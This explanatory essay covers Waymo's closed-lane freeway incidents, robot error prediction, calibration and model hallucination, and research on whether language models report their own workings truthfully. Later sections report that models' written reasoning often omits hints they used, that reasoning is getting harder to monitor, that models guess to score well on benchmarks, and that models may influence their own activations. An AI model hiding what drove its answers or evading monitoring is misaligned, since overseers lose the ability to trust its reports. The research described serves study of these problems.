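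The failures recurred in eight incidents involving closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and in three more on November 9, according to the company's recall documents (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). That week, three cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another car appeared to try to get around police who were holding back traffic on a different freeway. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting November 11. In a statement to KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*), the department called the cars an "imminent hazard" to people working in construction zones and noted that the new incidents followed earlier restrictions and repairs. Waymo then restricted freeway driving in its other markets too. By the end of November it had recalled all 4,488 of its cars,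 and its only fix for closed lanes was still to keep the cars off freeways.

Waymo says that none of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury, so they would not have appeared in its crash statistics even if those had included freeways. A car that drives through an empty closure has the same crash record as one that stops at the cones, and the records differ only when a worker is standing in the lane. Vandenburgh describes this situation, in which a good outcome could easily have been a bad one.

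There is no comparable count of how often human drivers enter closed lanes, so the incidents do not show that Waymo is worse than people on freeways overall. But they are a reason to treat its record on city streets as weak evidence of how it will handle freeway closures. A person who has learned what cones mean in town will usually understand them on a freeway, and an examiner can rely on that when issuing a single licence for both. Cars that run the same software can also repeat one another's mistake, as the three near Burlingame did. The department's order still allows Waymo to drive on city streets. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo will have to prove its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions before it can return to freeways.

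## Whether a system knows when it is likely to be wrong

A self-driving car that misreads a closed lane does less harm if it can detect that it may be wrong, because it can then slow down or request help. The simplest kind of introspection is for a system to estimate its own chance of error. This requires only a signal that rises when an error is likely, not insight into how the system works.

### Robots that predict their own failures

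Roboticists worked on this problem long before chatbots became popular. In *Introspective Classification for Robot Perception*, Grimmett, Triebel and colleagues (2015) trained seven kinds of classifier to tell stop signs from signs that ban lorries. All seven classified every test sign correctly. The researchers then tested them on five other kinds of sign, such as "roadworks ahead", for which both available answers were wrong. A classifier that measures its own uncertainty well should give each answer a probability of about 50% on these signs.

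Grimmett and colleagues measured uncertainty on a scale from 0 (certain) to 1 (50:50). On the new signs, classifiers based on Gaussian processes averaged between 0.54 and 0.93, depending on the sign. Another classifier, LogitBoost, never averaged more than 0.06. A score of 0.02 corresponds to 99.8% confidence. The classifiers differ because many boundaries would separate the two kinds of training sign equally well. LogitBoost uses one of them, while a Gaussian process averages over all the plausible ones, which classify familiar signs the same way but strange signs differently.

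Such confidence matters when some errors are much worse than others. If hitting something is 1,000 times as bad as stopping for nothing, a car should stop whenever the chance of an obstacle is above about 0.1%. If its classifier wrongly gives a 99.99% probability that the road is clear, the car will drive on. Grimmett and colleagues argue that giving collisions more weight doesn't fix this if the probabilities are unreliable. A classifier can also be underconfident. On other tasks, one type, the random forest, rarely gave probabilities far from 50:50, even when it was right.

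A second approach trains a separate model to predict when the first will fail. Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016), in *Introspective Perception*, built one for a small drone that flew through a forest using a single forward-facing camera. The drone's main system estimated the distance to each object and picked a path among the trees. The second model worked as follows:

- Its input was the current video frame and the apparent motion between recent frames.
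- Its training labels came from a stereo pair of cameras, which measure distance more reliably. The researchers ran both systems on the same flights and recorded how many of the candidate paths the main system had correctly judged to be safe or blocked.
- Its output was a score from 0 to 1 for how likely the main system was to fail. Above 0.5, the drone made sideways movements for three seconds at a time until the view improved.

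With this addition, the drone flew more than 1,000 metres on average before a pilot had to step in, clearly further than without it. The second model flagged overexposed images, sharp turns and open ground, which it had not seen in training. It also predicted errors better than the main system's estimate of its uncertainty. "Introspection" is an odd name for this, because the second model received only the camera images and none of the main system's internal calculations, which made it more like an experienced colleague who knows which scans a particular radiologist tends to misread.

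Later robots collected their own training labels. In *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2023), robots checked their sensors against each other during normal operation, so the error predictor kept improving in the places where they worked. Rabiee and Biswas also point out that a robot with good error estimates can ask for human supervision only when it needs it. These vision systems are now outdated, but their design is still useful because the warning leads directly to a safer action, without a user having to interpret it.

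### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence estimate can be good in two ways. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. The evaluator sorts answers into groups with similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

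expected calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. A value of 0 is perfect.

The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 means confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones no better than chance.

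Suppose two systems each answer ten questions and get seven right.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in its 7 right answers | 70% | 95% |
| Confidence in its 3 wrong answers | 70% | 65% |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.23 |
| AUC | 0.5 | 1 |

System A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user find the three mistakes. System B is overconfident, yet a user who notices that its 65% answers are always wrong can catch every error. A developer can fix B's overconfidence by relabelling its confidence levels, but relabelling can't help users find A's mistakes because A gives every answer the same confidence. Jacovi and colleagues' point that trust depends on access to the pattern separating right answers from wrong ones is therefore about discrimination.

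### Declining to answer

A system that is reliably more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones can answer when it is confident and pass the other cases to someone else. Researchers call this selective answering and measure it by coverage (the share of questions the system answers) and accuracy on those questions. Suppose a well-calibrated system is 95% sure on 40 questions, 80% sure on 30 and 50% sure on another 30. If it answers all 100, it should get about 77% right. Leaving out the 30 it is least sure of lowers coverage to 70% but should raise accuracy to about 89%.

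| When the system answers | Coverage | Accuracy on answered questions | Wrong answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 100% | 77% | 23 |
| When at least 80% sure | 70% | 89% | 8 |
| When at least 95% sure | 40% | 95% | 2 |

Each step removes errors but also discards correct answers. Half of the 30 least certain answers would have been correct. The right threshold depends on how serious an error would be and on who handles the cases the system doesn't answer. In medicine, those cases may go to a doctor, who then sees an unusually hard selection. System A has no useful threshold because it must answer everything or nothing.

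Daftry and colleagues tested their drone's error predictor by discarding the images it rated least reliable and measuring the average error on the rest. The error fell clearly faster than it would have if they had discarded images at random.

### Three estimates of a language model's confidence

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens and calculates a probability for each possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter "B" can serve as the model's confidence in answer B. This works well for models that have only learned to predict text. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave an expected calibration error of 0.007 on a set of exam questions at that stage. The error rose to 0.074 after reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce answers that score well.

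Token probabilities are harder to use when a model answers in its own words. "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" are the same answer, but each gets only part of the probability. The probabilities also measure how likely the wording is, not how likely the claim is to be true.

A second method is to ask the model to state its confidence. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, cite work by Xiong and colleagues in which stated confidence clustered between 80% and 100% regardless of accuracy. But Tian and colleagues (2023) found in *Just Ask for Calibration* that for chat models of that period, stated confidence was usually better calibrated than token probabilities on sets of factual questions. These findings are compatible, because stated confidence can be poorly calibrated and still be better calibrated than token probabilities.

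The third method is to ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar and colleagues, 2024) improved on this by grouping answers that mean the same thing before measuring how much they vary. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives one example where repetition works and another where it would mislead. When DeepSeek-V3 was asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials, although there is only one.

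As with the repeated questions discussed earlier, agreement detects guessing better than it detects settled mistakes. It also multiplies the cost of an answer.

### Why models guess

A model can have useful information about its own uncertainty and still give a wrong answer instead of declining. Kalai and colleagues trace this to both stages of training.

In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, but some facts follow no pattern that it could learn. For example, a person's name doesn't reveal their birthday. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that a model at this stage will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) derived an earlier version of this result. The theory doesn't imply that a finished product must make such errors, because a program that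 looked up answers in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never invent a birthday.

The second stage could teach a model to say "I don't know", but most tests discourage it. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and 0 by saying "I don't know", so guessing is always the better strategy. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave partial credit. They compare models to students who bluff in exams, though students also learn outside school that bluffing can be embarrassing.

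Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score from answering with a probability p of being right is then:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is above zero only if p is greater than the threshold t. When t is 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. At 80% confidence, a model's expected score from answering is 0.8 − 1.8 = −1, so it should decline. At 95% confidence, the expected score is 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5, so it should answer.

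The argument proves that such tests reward guessing, but not how much of models' guessing comes from developers' efforts to do well on them. People's preferences may add to the problem. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues, 2024) examined the human ratings that developers use in training and found a bias against text that expresses uncertainty. A model trained to please such raters would learn to sound sure even if every benchmark stopped rewarding guessing.

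### How often leading models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark that penalizes wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The models have no web search, and their instructions are to answer only if confident, because declining is better than being wrong. Another AI model grades each answer. What the firm calls the hallucination rate is:

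hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined)

The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model failed to answer correctly, not by the total number of answers it gave.

The firm released a revised set of 3,000 questions in October 2026. The October figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the November figures come from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The "effort" setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

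| Model and effort | Date | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | November | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, maximum | November | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | October | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | October | 4% |

At medium effort, Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was also 4%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

A low rate doesn't make a model's answers dependable, as two invented models show.

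| Out of 100 questions | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 80 | 30 |
| Wrong | 12 | 14 |
| Declined | 8 | 56 |
| Hallucination rate | 12/20 = 60% | 14/70 = 20% |
| Wrong among answers given | 12/92 = 13% | 14/44 = 32% |

Model P guesses more readily when it lacks the answer, but a user who receives an answer from P has less reason to doubt it. Real models can resemble P. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy on the revised test, at 79%, and a net score (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) of 67. It must have been wrong on about 12% of the questions, which implies a hallucination rate between 50% and 65%. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

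The word "guess" can also mislead, because a wrong answer counts the same whether the model had strong signs of doubt or had absorbed a falsehood from its training text, and a lucky guess counts as a right answer. The grader records a question as declined only if the model gives no answer, so "I'm not sure, but 1987" counts as wrong if the year is wrong. The test therefore does not measure expressions of doubt, which were much more common in some developers' models than in others in Kelly and colleagues' study. A high rate also does not prove poor calibration. Under the net score, a model gains on average by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure, and a perfectly calibrated model that did so would still make many mistakes.

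Rates still differ widely between models, and they can change quickly. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% on the original questions, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*. The rate for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was 38 points lower, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, and Gemini 4 Argon later reached 4% on the revised set. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51% on the questions in use that September, down from its predecessor's 92%. The revision makes exact comparisons across versions unreliable, but drops this large suggest that the tendency to guess depends heavily on training choices. Jackson and colleagues had already found that a model's general ability poorly predicted its rate.

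### People's own overconfidence

People are poor judges of their own knowledge too. In one experiment, Alpert and Raiffa asked business students for ranges that they were 98% sure contained various unknown quantities. The truth lay outside the range about 40% of the time instead of 2%. Training and feedback can make a large difference, though. Murphy and Winkler found in the 1970s that American weather forecasters were very well calibrated. For example, it rained on about 30% of the days for which they gave a 30% chance. Forecasters make similar judgments every day and soon learn whether they were right.

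Margondai and colleagues write that human experts are far from perfectly calibrated but typically know the limits of their competence in a way that current models do not. They cite measurements for the models but none for the experts, so their claim about experts is more a plausible impression than a finding. The example of the forecasters suggests that the claim is true of some experts and depends on the feedback they get.

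Direct comparisons between people and chatbots are rarer. Cash and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, asked both to predict how well they would do on several tasks and then to estimate how well they had done. Both were often overconfident beforehand. People usually moved their estimates towards the truth after trying a task, but the chatbots often did not. In one task, a version of Gemini identified fewer than one of 20 sketches on average and afterwards estimated that it had got about 14 right. The chatbots are now old, but the experiment isolates the ability to notice that something has gone badly, which people value in each other.

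### What readers take from a model's words

A model's good internal estimate of how likely it is to be right helps users only if the model conveys it to them. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) compared a model's internal confidence in its answers with people's judgments of how likely those answers were to be right. Participants saw the model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, each with an explanation by the model.

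Readers who saw the models' usual explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. The models' internal confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better than readers did. Longer explanations made readers more confident, but the answers were no more accurate. By Jacovi and colleagues' definition, the added trust was unwarranted.

Steyvers and colleagues then had the models rewrite their explanations to express different degrees of certainty. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, which the fluent standard explanations had obscured, readers became better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

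The way a system words its doubt affects how much people rely on it. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people to answer medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the system expressed doubt in the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."), participants agreed with its answers less often, had less confidence in it and gave more accurate answers themselves. Their accuracy seems to have improved because they followed fewer of the system's wrong answers, although they still followed some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

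Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues found that users relied heavily on a model's answers whether or not the answers contained expressions of certainty. If a model's answers rarely express doubt, readers may take plain statements as confident ones.

### Better decisions or just less reliance

People's trust ratings can differ from how they behave, so lower ratings don't show whether expressions of doubt help. *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2018) describes an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which feedback about a system's performance raised people's stated trust, but their behaviour did not match it. Even if people do rely on a system less, that may be good or bad, depending on which answers they stop following.

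Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 70 right. Users follow every plain answer, but choose the opposite of half the answers worded with doubt.

| Where the model expresses doubt | Wrong answers followed | Right answers rejected | Users' total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| On 40 answers, 24 of them wrong | 18 | 8 | 26 |
| On 40 answers at random, 12 of them wrong | 24 | 14 | 38 |
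| On every answer | 15 | 35 | 50 |

Expressing doubt reduces overreliance in every case, and expressing it about every answer reduces overreliance most. But users make fewer errors overall only when the doubt is mainly about wrong answers. An experiment that measured only overreliance would therefore make the worst policy, doubting every answer, look like the best. Most of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed risk this mistake because they did not measure underreliance.

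Even informative confidence may not improve decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, people predicted strangers' incomes with a model's help. Those who saw the model's confidence followed its advice more when confidence was high and less when it was low, as a designer would hope, but their final decisions were no more accurate. As noted earlier, they tended to err where the model did, so those who rejected its advice had no better answer of their own.

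This may explain why Raees and Papangelis include displays of uncertainty among the measures with no explicit effect. A warning of likely error is most useful to someone who can act on it, such as a radiologist who can order another scan or a reader who can check a source. The forest drone could also act on its warnings by moving sideways until it had a clearer view.

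## Whether a model's reports about its own workings are true

People often want to know how a colleague arrived at a piece of advice, and chatbots readily answer the same question about their own. A true answer would be valuable, because what Jacovi and colleagues call intrinsic trust requires the user to understand how a system reached its output. But a model trained on many human explanations can write a convincing one whether or not it matches what happened inside the network.

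People also give convincing explanations that are false. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their choices much as an onlooker would, by naming a plausible cause, and are right only when that cause is the real one.

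In a "choice blindness" experiment, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographed faces and asked which face was more attractive. The researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. Many explained a choice they had not made, sometimes citing a detail, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had.

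Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are feeling, attending to or planning. But people lack reliable access to the causes of their choices. A machine that gave false reasons for some of its decisions would therefore not fall short of the human standard.

### Rival definitions of machine introspection

Researchers disagree about what a model must do to count as introspecting. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) offer a "lightweight" definition, under which a report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the report.

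Comșa and Shanahan illustrate their test for introspection with two examples from Google's Gemini models. When asked to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process, Gemini reported that it had read the poem aloud several times, which it could not do. Comșa and Shanahan attribute the description to imitation of human writers, so it fails their test. In the other example, they asked Gemini whether its temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are, was high or low. The model cannot read this setting directly. At a low setting, Gemini correctly answered "relatively low" and pointed to how consistent its responses had been. Comșa and Shanahan count this as minimal introspection because the temperature affected the text, which in turn affected the report. At a high setting, Gemini did not answer the same question accurately.

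Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that this definition is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person can correctly report a fever, and the fever caused the report, but they learned of it from a thermometer that anyone else in the room could read. Song and colleagues therefore require privileged access, meaning that the process must give more reliable information about the system's internal states than any process an outsider could use with no more computation.

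Researchers asked four GPT and Gemini models to write a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), then judge whether their own temperature, the setting that controls how random their output is, was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. Their judgments were no more accurate than chance, or than those of other models given the same prompt and sentence.

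Temperature is a poor test case, though. Software applies it after the network has calculated how likely each next word is, so the network's own activity contains no record of the current setting. A model's failure to report it is weak evidence about whether models can report states that they do compute.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, also require the report to come from a second-order representation, an internal state about another internal state, such as "I produced this answer by guessing". They imagine a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the network's activity passes a threshold. The rule could be accurate and use information that no reader of the text has, but nothing in it represents the network's state as its own.

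Privileged access and accuracy seem to be enough for a user who only wants to know whether to believe a particular report, just as a smoke alarm is useful without any concept of smoke. The stricter requirement matters more when someone wants to generalize from one kind of report to another. If a system uses a threshold rule to answer one question correctly, that success is no reason to believe its explanation of why it rejected a loan application.

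Comșa and Shanahan can reply that even people may not meet the stricter definitions. Some philosophers hold that people learn about their own minds by the same kind of inference they use to understand others, which is close to what Nisbett and Wilson found. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this view but say they are criticizing the stronger claim that models have a dedicated capacity to inspect their own internal states.

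### Models that predict themselves

One way to test for privileged access is to see whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than a well-informed outsider can. In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict features of its own answers to hypothetical questions, such as the second letter of what it would write. They then trained a different model on records of the first model's behaviour and gave it the same test. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama predicted itself correctly about 48% of the time, compared with about 32% for GPT-4o trained on Llama's answers.

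GPT-4o was the more capable model overall, so Llama's advantage suggests that Llama had information about itself that was not in the training records. The advantage did not extend to more complex tasks. Singh and colleagues also point out that a model may succeed by simulating itself. To predict the second letter of its answer, it can work out the answer and read off the letter. An outsider would work out a different answer, so this is privileged access, but it does not require the model to inspect its own workings.

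In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can accurately report the reasons for their choices. They trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to choose between flats, between loans, and between other sets of options, using randomly generated weights for features such as natural light and quiet surroundings. The models then reported how heavily they had weighed each feature. These reports tracked the learned weights, and training the models to report weights made the reports more accurate. Because the weights were random, a model could not have found them by guessing what people usually want in a flat.

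Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers failed this kind of question, while the models did fairly well on it. But the models may have stored a fact about themselves during training, as a person may know they hate noise without observing how it affects a particular choice. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. A stored fact can also go out of date if later training changes how the model decides.

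### Detecting a planted thought

A network turns its input into an answer through many layers of calculation, and the numbers that it calculates along the way are its activations. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, changed these numbers and asked Claude models whether they noticed anything. The method, concept injection, works as follows:

- Lindsey records the activations at one layer just before the model replies to "Tell me about dust", and subtracts the average for the same request with other words. What remains is a pattern that represents dust.
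- He tells the model that a researcher can inject thoughts into its network and will do so on some trials.
- He adds the dust pattern to the activations while the model answers whether it detects an injected thought and what it is about.

An answer counts as a success only if it is coherent, reports an injection before mentioning the injected concept, and names that concept correctly. The order matters because a model that has already begun writing about dust could infer the injection from the odd word in its own text. In one failure, Claude Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence and then changed its answer.

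| Test of Claude Opus 4.1 | Result |
|---|---|
| Concept injected at the best layer and strength | Detected and named in about 20% of trials |
| Nothing injected | No false alarms in 100 trials |
| Random pattern injected at greater strength | Noticed in 9 of 100 trials |
| Concept injected, but the model is asked only whether it is experiencing anything unusual | 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness |
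| Concept injected during unrelated yes-or-no questions | No increase in "yes" answers |

The last row rules out the explanation that injections make the model say "yes" to everything. But the model failed on about 80% of trials even under the most favourable conditions. It often missed weak injections, and strong ones took over its answer, so that injecting "dust" made it report seeing a speck of dust. Some model versions that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals also claimed to detect injections when there were none.

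Lindsey thinks the experiment supports only the models' claims to have detected a concept and their naming of it. The models often added that the thought felt intrusive or emotional, and he warns that they may have invented these details. He also acknowledges that the experiment gives only indirect evidence of the second-order representation that Singh and colleagues require.

Later work gives stronger evidence that models can detect an injected concept than that they can name it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) injected 821 concepts into open-weight Qwen and Llama models. Both detected a substantial share of the injections and gave no false alarms in trials without one (30 for one model, 50 for the other). But they often named the wrong concept, frequently guessing "apple". Lindsey had noticed something similar in a version of Claude Opus 4 that gave false alarms,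 in which the concepts it made up were most often "apple" and "elephant". These models seem to detect an anomaly and then supply a plausible cause, much as people do in Nisbett and Wilson's account.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes an argument for taking the detection seriously. The pattern for "dust" has no direct connection to the idea of an injection, so it should not make the model report one unless something in the network connects the two.

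A model's ability to introspect also depends heavily on the prompt. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), adding a document about introspection helped a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model but lowered the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 75% to 38%. A user could hardly predict which prompt would produce the more truthful report.

### The case for something simpler

Singh and colleagues re-examined two kinds of experiment that researchers had taken as evidence of introspection. In one, researchers calculate labels from a model's internal activity, show the model some labelled examples and ask it to label new ones. Success would show that the model has privileged access to that activity only if the labels can't be worked out from the input alone.

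In one such study, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues gave models prompts that contradicted what they had learned, for example by suggesting that the capital of France is Rome. They sorted the cases into three groups by how strongly the model's activity favoured one of the two answers, then asked the model to predict the group. Two models were right in 42% to 54% of cases, depending on the model and on which answer was used for the grouping. Singh and colleagues then trained a simple classifier that was given only the representations of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", before the network had processed them in context. It was right in 50% to 57% of cases. They suspect it used clues such as how common a name is.

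The classifier may have learned from many more examples than the 30 that the models saw, so the comparison was not a fair test of skill. But for the argument to hold, it is enough that someone could predict the labels without looking inside the model. A further test, on a different set of labels, also supports the argument. When Singh and colleagues scrambled the labels used to define the internal signal, so that it no longer matched any obvious property of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always giving the most common answer.

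They also re-examined concept injection, where the input cannot reveal the answer because it is the same with and without an injection. They object that every injected trial was also unusual, so a model that detects only irregularity would get the same score as one that detects tampering. To separate the two, they added a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept but they leave its activations unchanged.

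Singh and colleagues reproduced Lindsey's result in Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B when the models could answer only "injection" or "nothing", but both models also labelled many gaslight trials as injections. When the researchers added a third option for manipulation through the prompt, Llama did little better than chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly chose "nothing".

If a model has just read that it is obsessed with something and has only two options, "injection" is an understandable answer. The three-option test is stronger evidence, although a model that favours one answer regardless of the condition may just be bad at the task. Singh and colleagues argue that success in Lindsey's test does not establish introspection. They do not conclude that the models they tested lack it, and they had no access to the Claude models that Lindsey tested.

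Lindsey had partly anticipated the objection, writing that a model might register only that a thought was unusual in its context. Even that would be privileged access in the injection trials, because someone reading the prompt would see nothing unusual. The evidence therefore fits a crude internal mechanism that sometimes responds to tampering but does not reliably identify the cause.

Whether models can control their internal states matters to anyone who wants to check their reports by monitoring their activations. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, borrowed a method from brain research in which people learn to change their brain activity by watching a score. They asked four Llama and Qwen models to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns while trying to maximize a score. A program calculated the score by measuring, for example, how positive the model's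 internal representation of the sentence was. Nobody told the models what the score measured, and the fixed wording kept them from raising it by writing something more cheerful.

Aoki and colleagues compared sessions that rewarded a positive representation with sessions that rewarded a negative one. They found a statistically significant difference in the expected direction in 45 of 120 comparisons, but the effects were small and inconsistent between models. The difference was significant in 24 of 40 comparisons for sentiment, but in only 8 of 40 for whether a statement was true. Some of the sentiment effect may not come from the model controlling its representation, since a conversation full of high scores could itself make the representation more positive. The models were small or mid-sized by current standards, so stronger ones might do better.

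### Written reasoning as a self-report

Most leading models now write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text resembles a record of how the model reached its answer, and developers read it to look for misbehaviour. A chain of thought is faithful if it accurately describes what produced the answer.

Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, showed that a model's explanation of its answer can leave out what influenced it. They gave GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model example questions in which the correct option was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) on new questions and justify it with reasoning that sounded relevant. Of 426 explanations for answers that followed such biases, only one mentioned the bias. The shoppers in the stockings study similarly gave reasons for their choice that left out the influence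 of the stockings' position.

Those models had not been trained specifically to reason, so Chen and colleagues (2025) tested ones that had in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured a particular answer. If the model switched to the hinted answer, they concluded that it had used the hint and checked whether the reasoning mentioned it:

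faithfulness = answers whose reasoning mentions the hint / answers that used the hint

"Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" tested whether models' written reasoning mentions a hint in the prompt when they use it to reach their answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%, and the rate was below 20% for many combinations of model and hint type. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

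Both of those models are now old. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested a wide range of open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across 12 models, and a model's training method predicted its faithfulness better than its size did. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* also cites evidence that training models only to reach correct answers can lower faithfulness by 10 to 14 percentage points without lowering accuracy. This makes sense, because such training rewards a correct answer whether or not the written steps produced it.

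The hint test covers only one kind of omission. A model could mention every hint and still write steps that don't affect its answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* therefore also measures whether a step is necessary, meaning that the answer changes without it, and whether it is sufficient to produce the answer. Other researchers have altered individual steps and found that changes beyond about 70% to 85% of the way through the reasoning no longer affected the answer. The steps after that point apparently just present an answer the model has already reached.

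There is no standard way to measure whether current models report their own workings truthfully. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (November 2026) found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but measure faithfulness differently. Google DeepMind has studied faithfulness in research papers but does not systematically include it in its safety reports. Mayne and colleagues, an outside group, have evaluated 18 leading models, which shows that a common test is possible.

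Models' written reasoning may also be getting less informative. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A model that needs written steps to solve a problem must do at least part of the work in them, but a model that can solve it without them could write almost anything and still give the same answer.

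### Translating internal activity into text

Researchers can also try to read a model's activations instead of relying on what it writes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic uses to investigate its models. One copy of the model under study learns to turn a set of activations into a short text, and a second copy learns to reconstruct the activations from that text alone. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction, on the theory that the text must then contain much of what the activations represent.

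The researchers measure success by comparing the reconstruction with a simple guess that always gives the average activations:

share explained = 1 − (error of the reconstruction / error of the average guess)

If the average guess has an error of 10 and the reconstruction has an error of 3, the text has captured 70% of the variation. The systems in the study reached 60% to 80%.

An accurate reconstruction does not prove the text is true, because the two copies could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for one by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

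The researchers also tested whether the texts describe something that affects behaviour. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about a hungry animal, the text for the end of the first line suggested that it planned to finish with "rabbit". They replaced the references to rabbits with references to mice, converted the edited text back into activations and used the difference to adjust the model. When the adjustment was strong enough, it worked about half the time, usually producing "mouse" or "house" as the last word.

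The method can reveal things that a model's own account leaves out. In one test, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The texts suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and relied on its own answer. A separate method of tracing the network's calculations supported this explanation.

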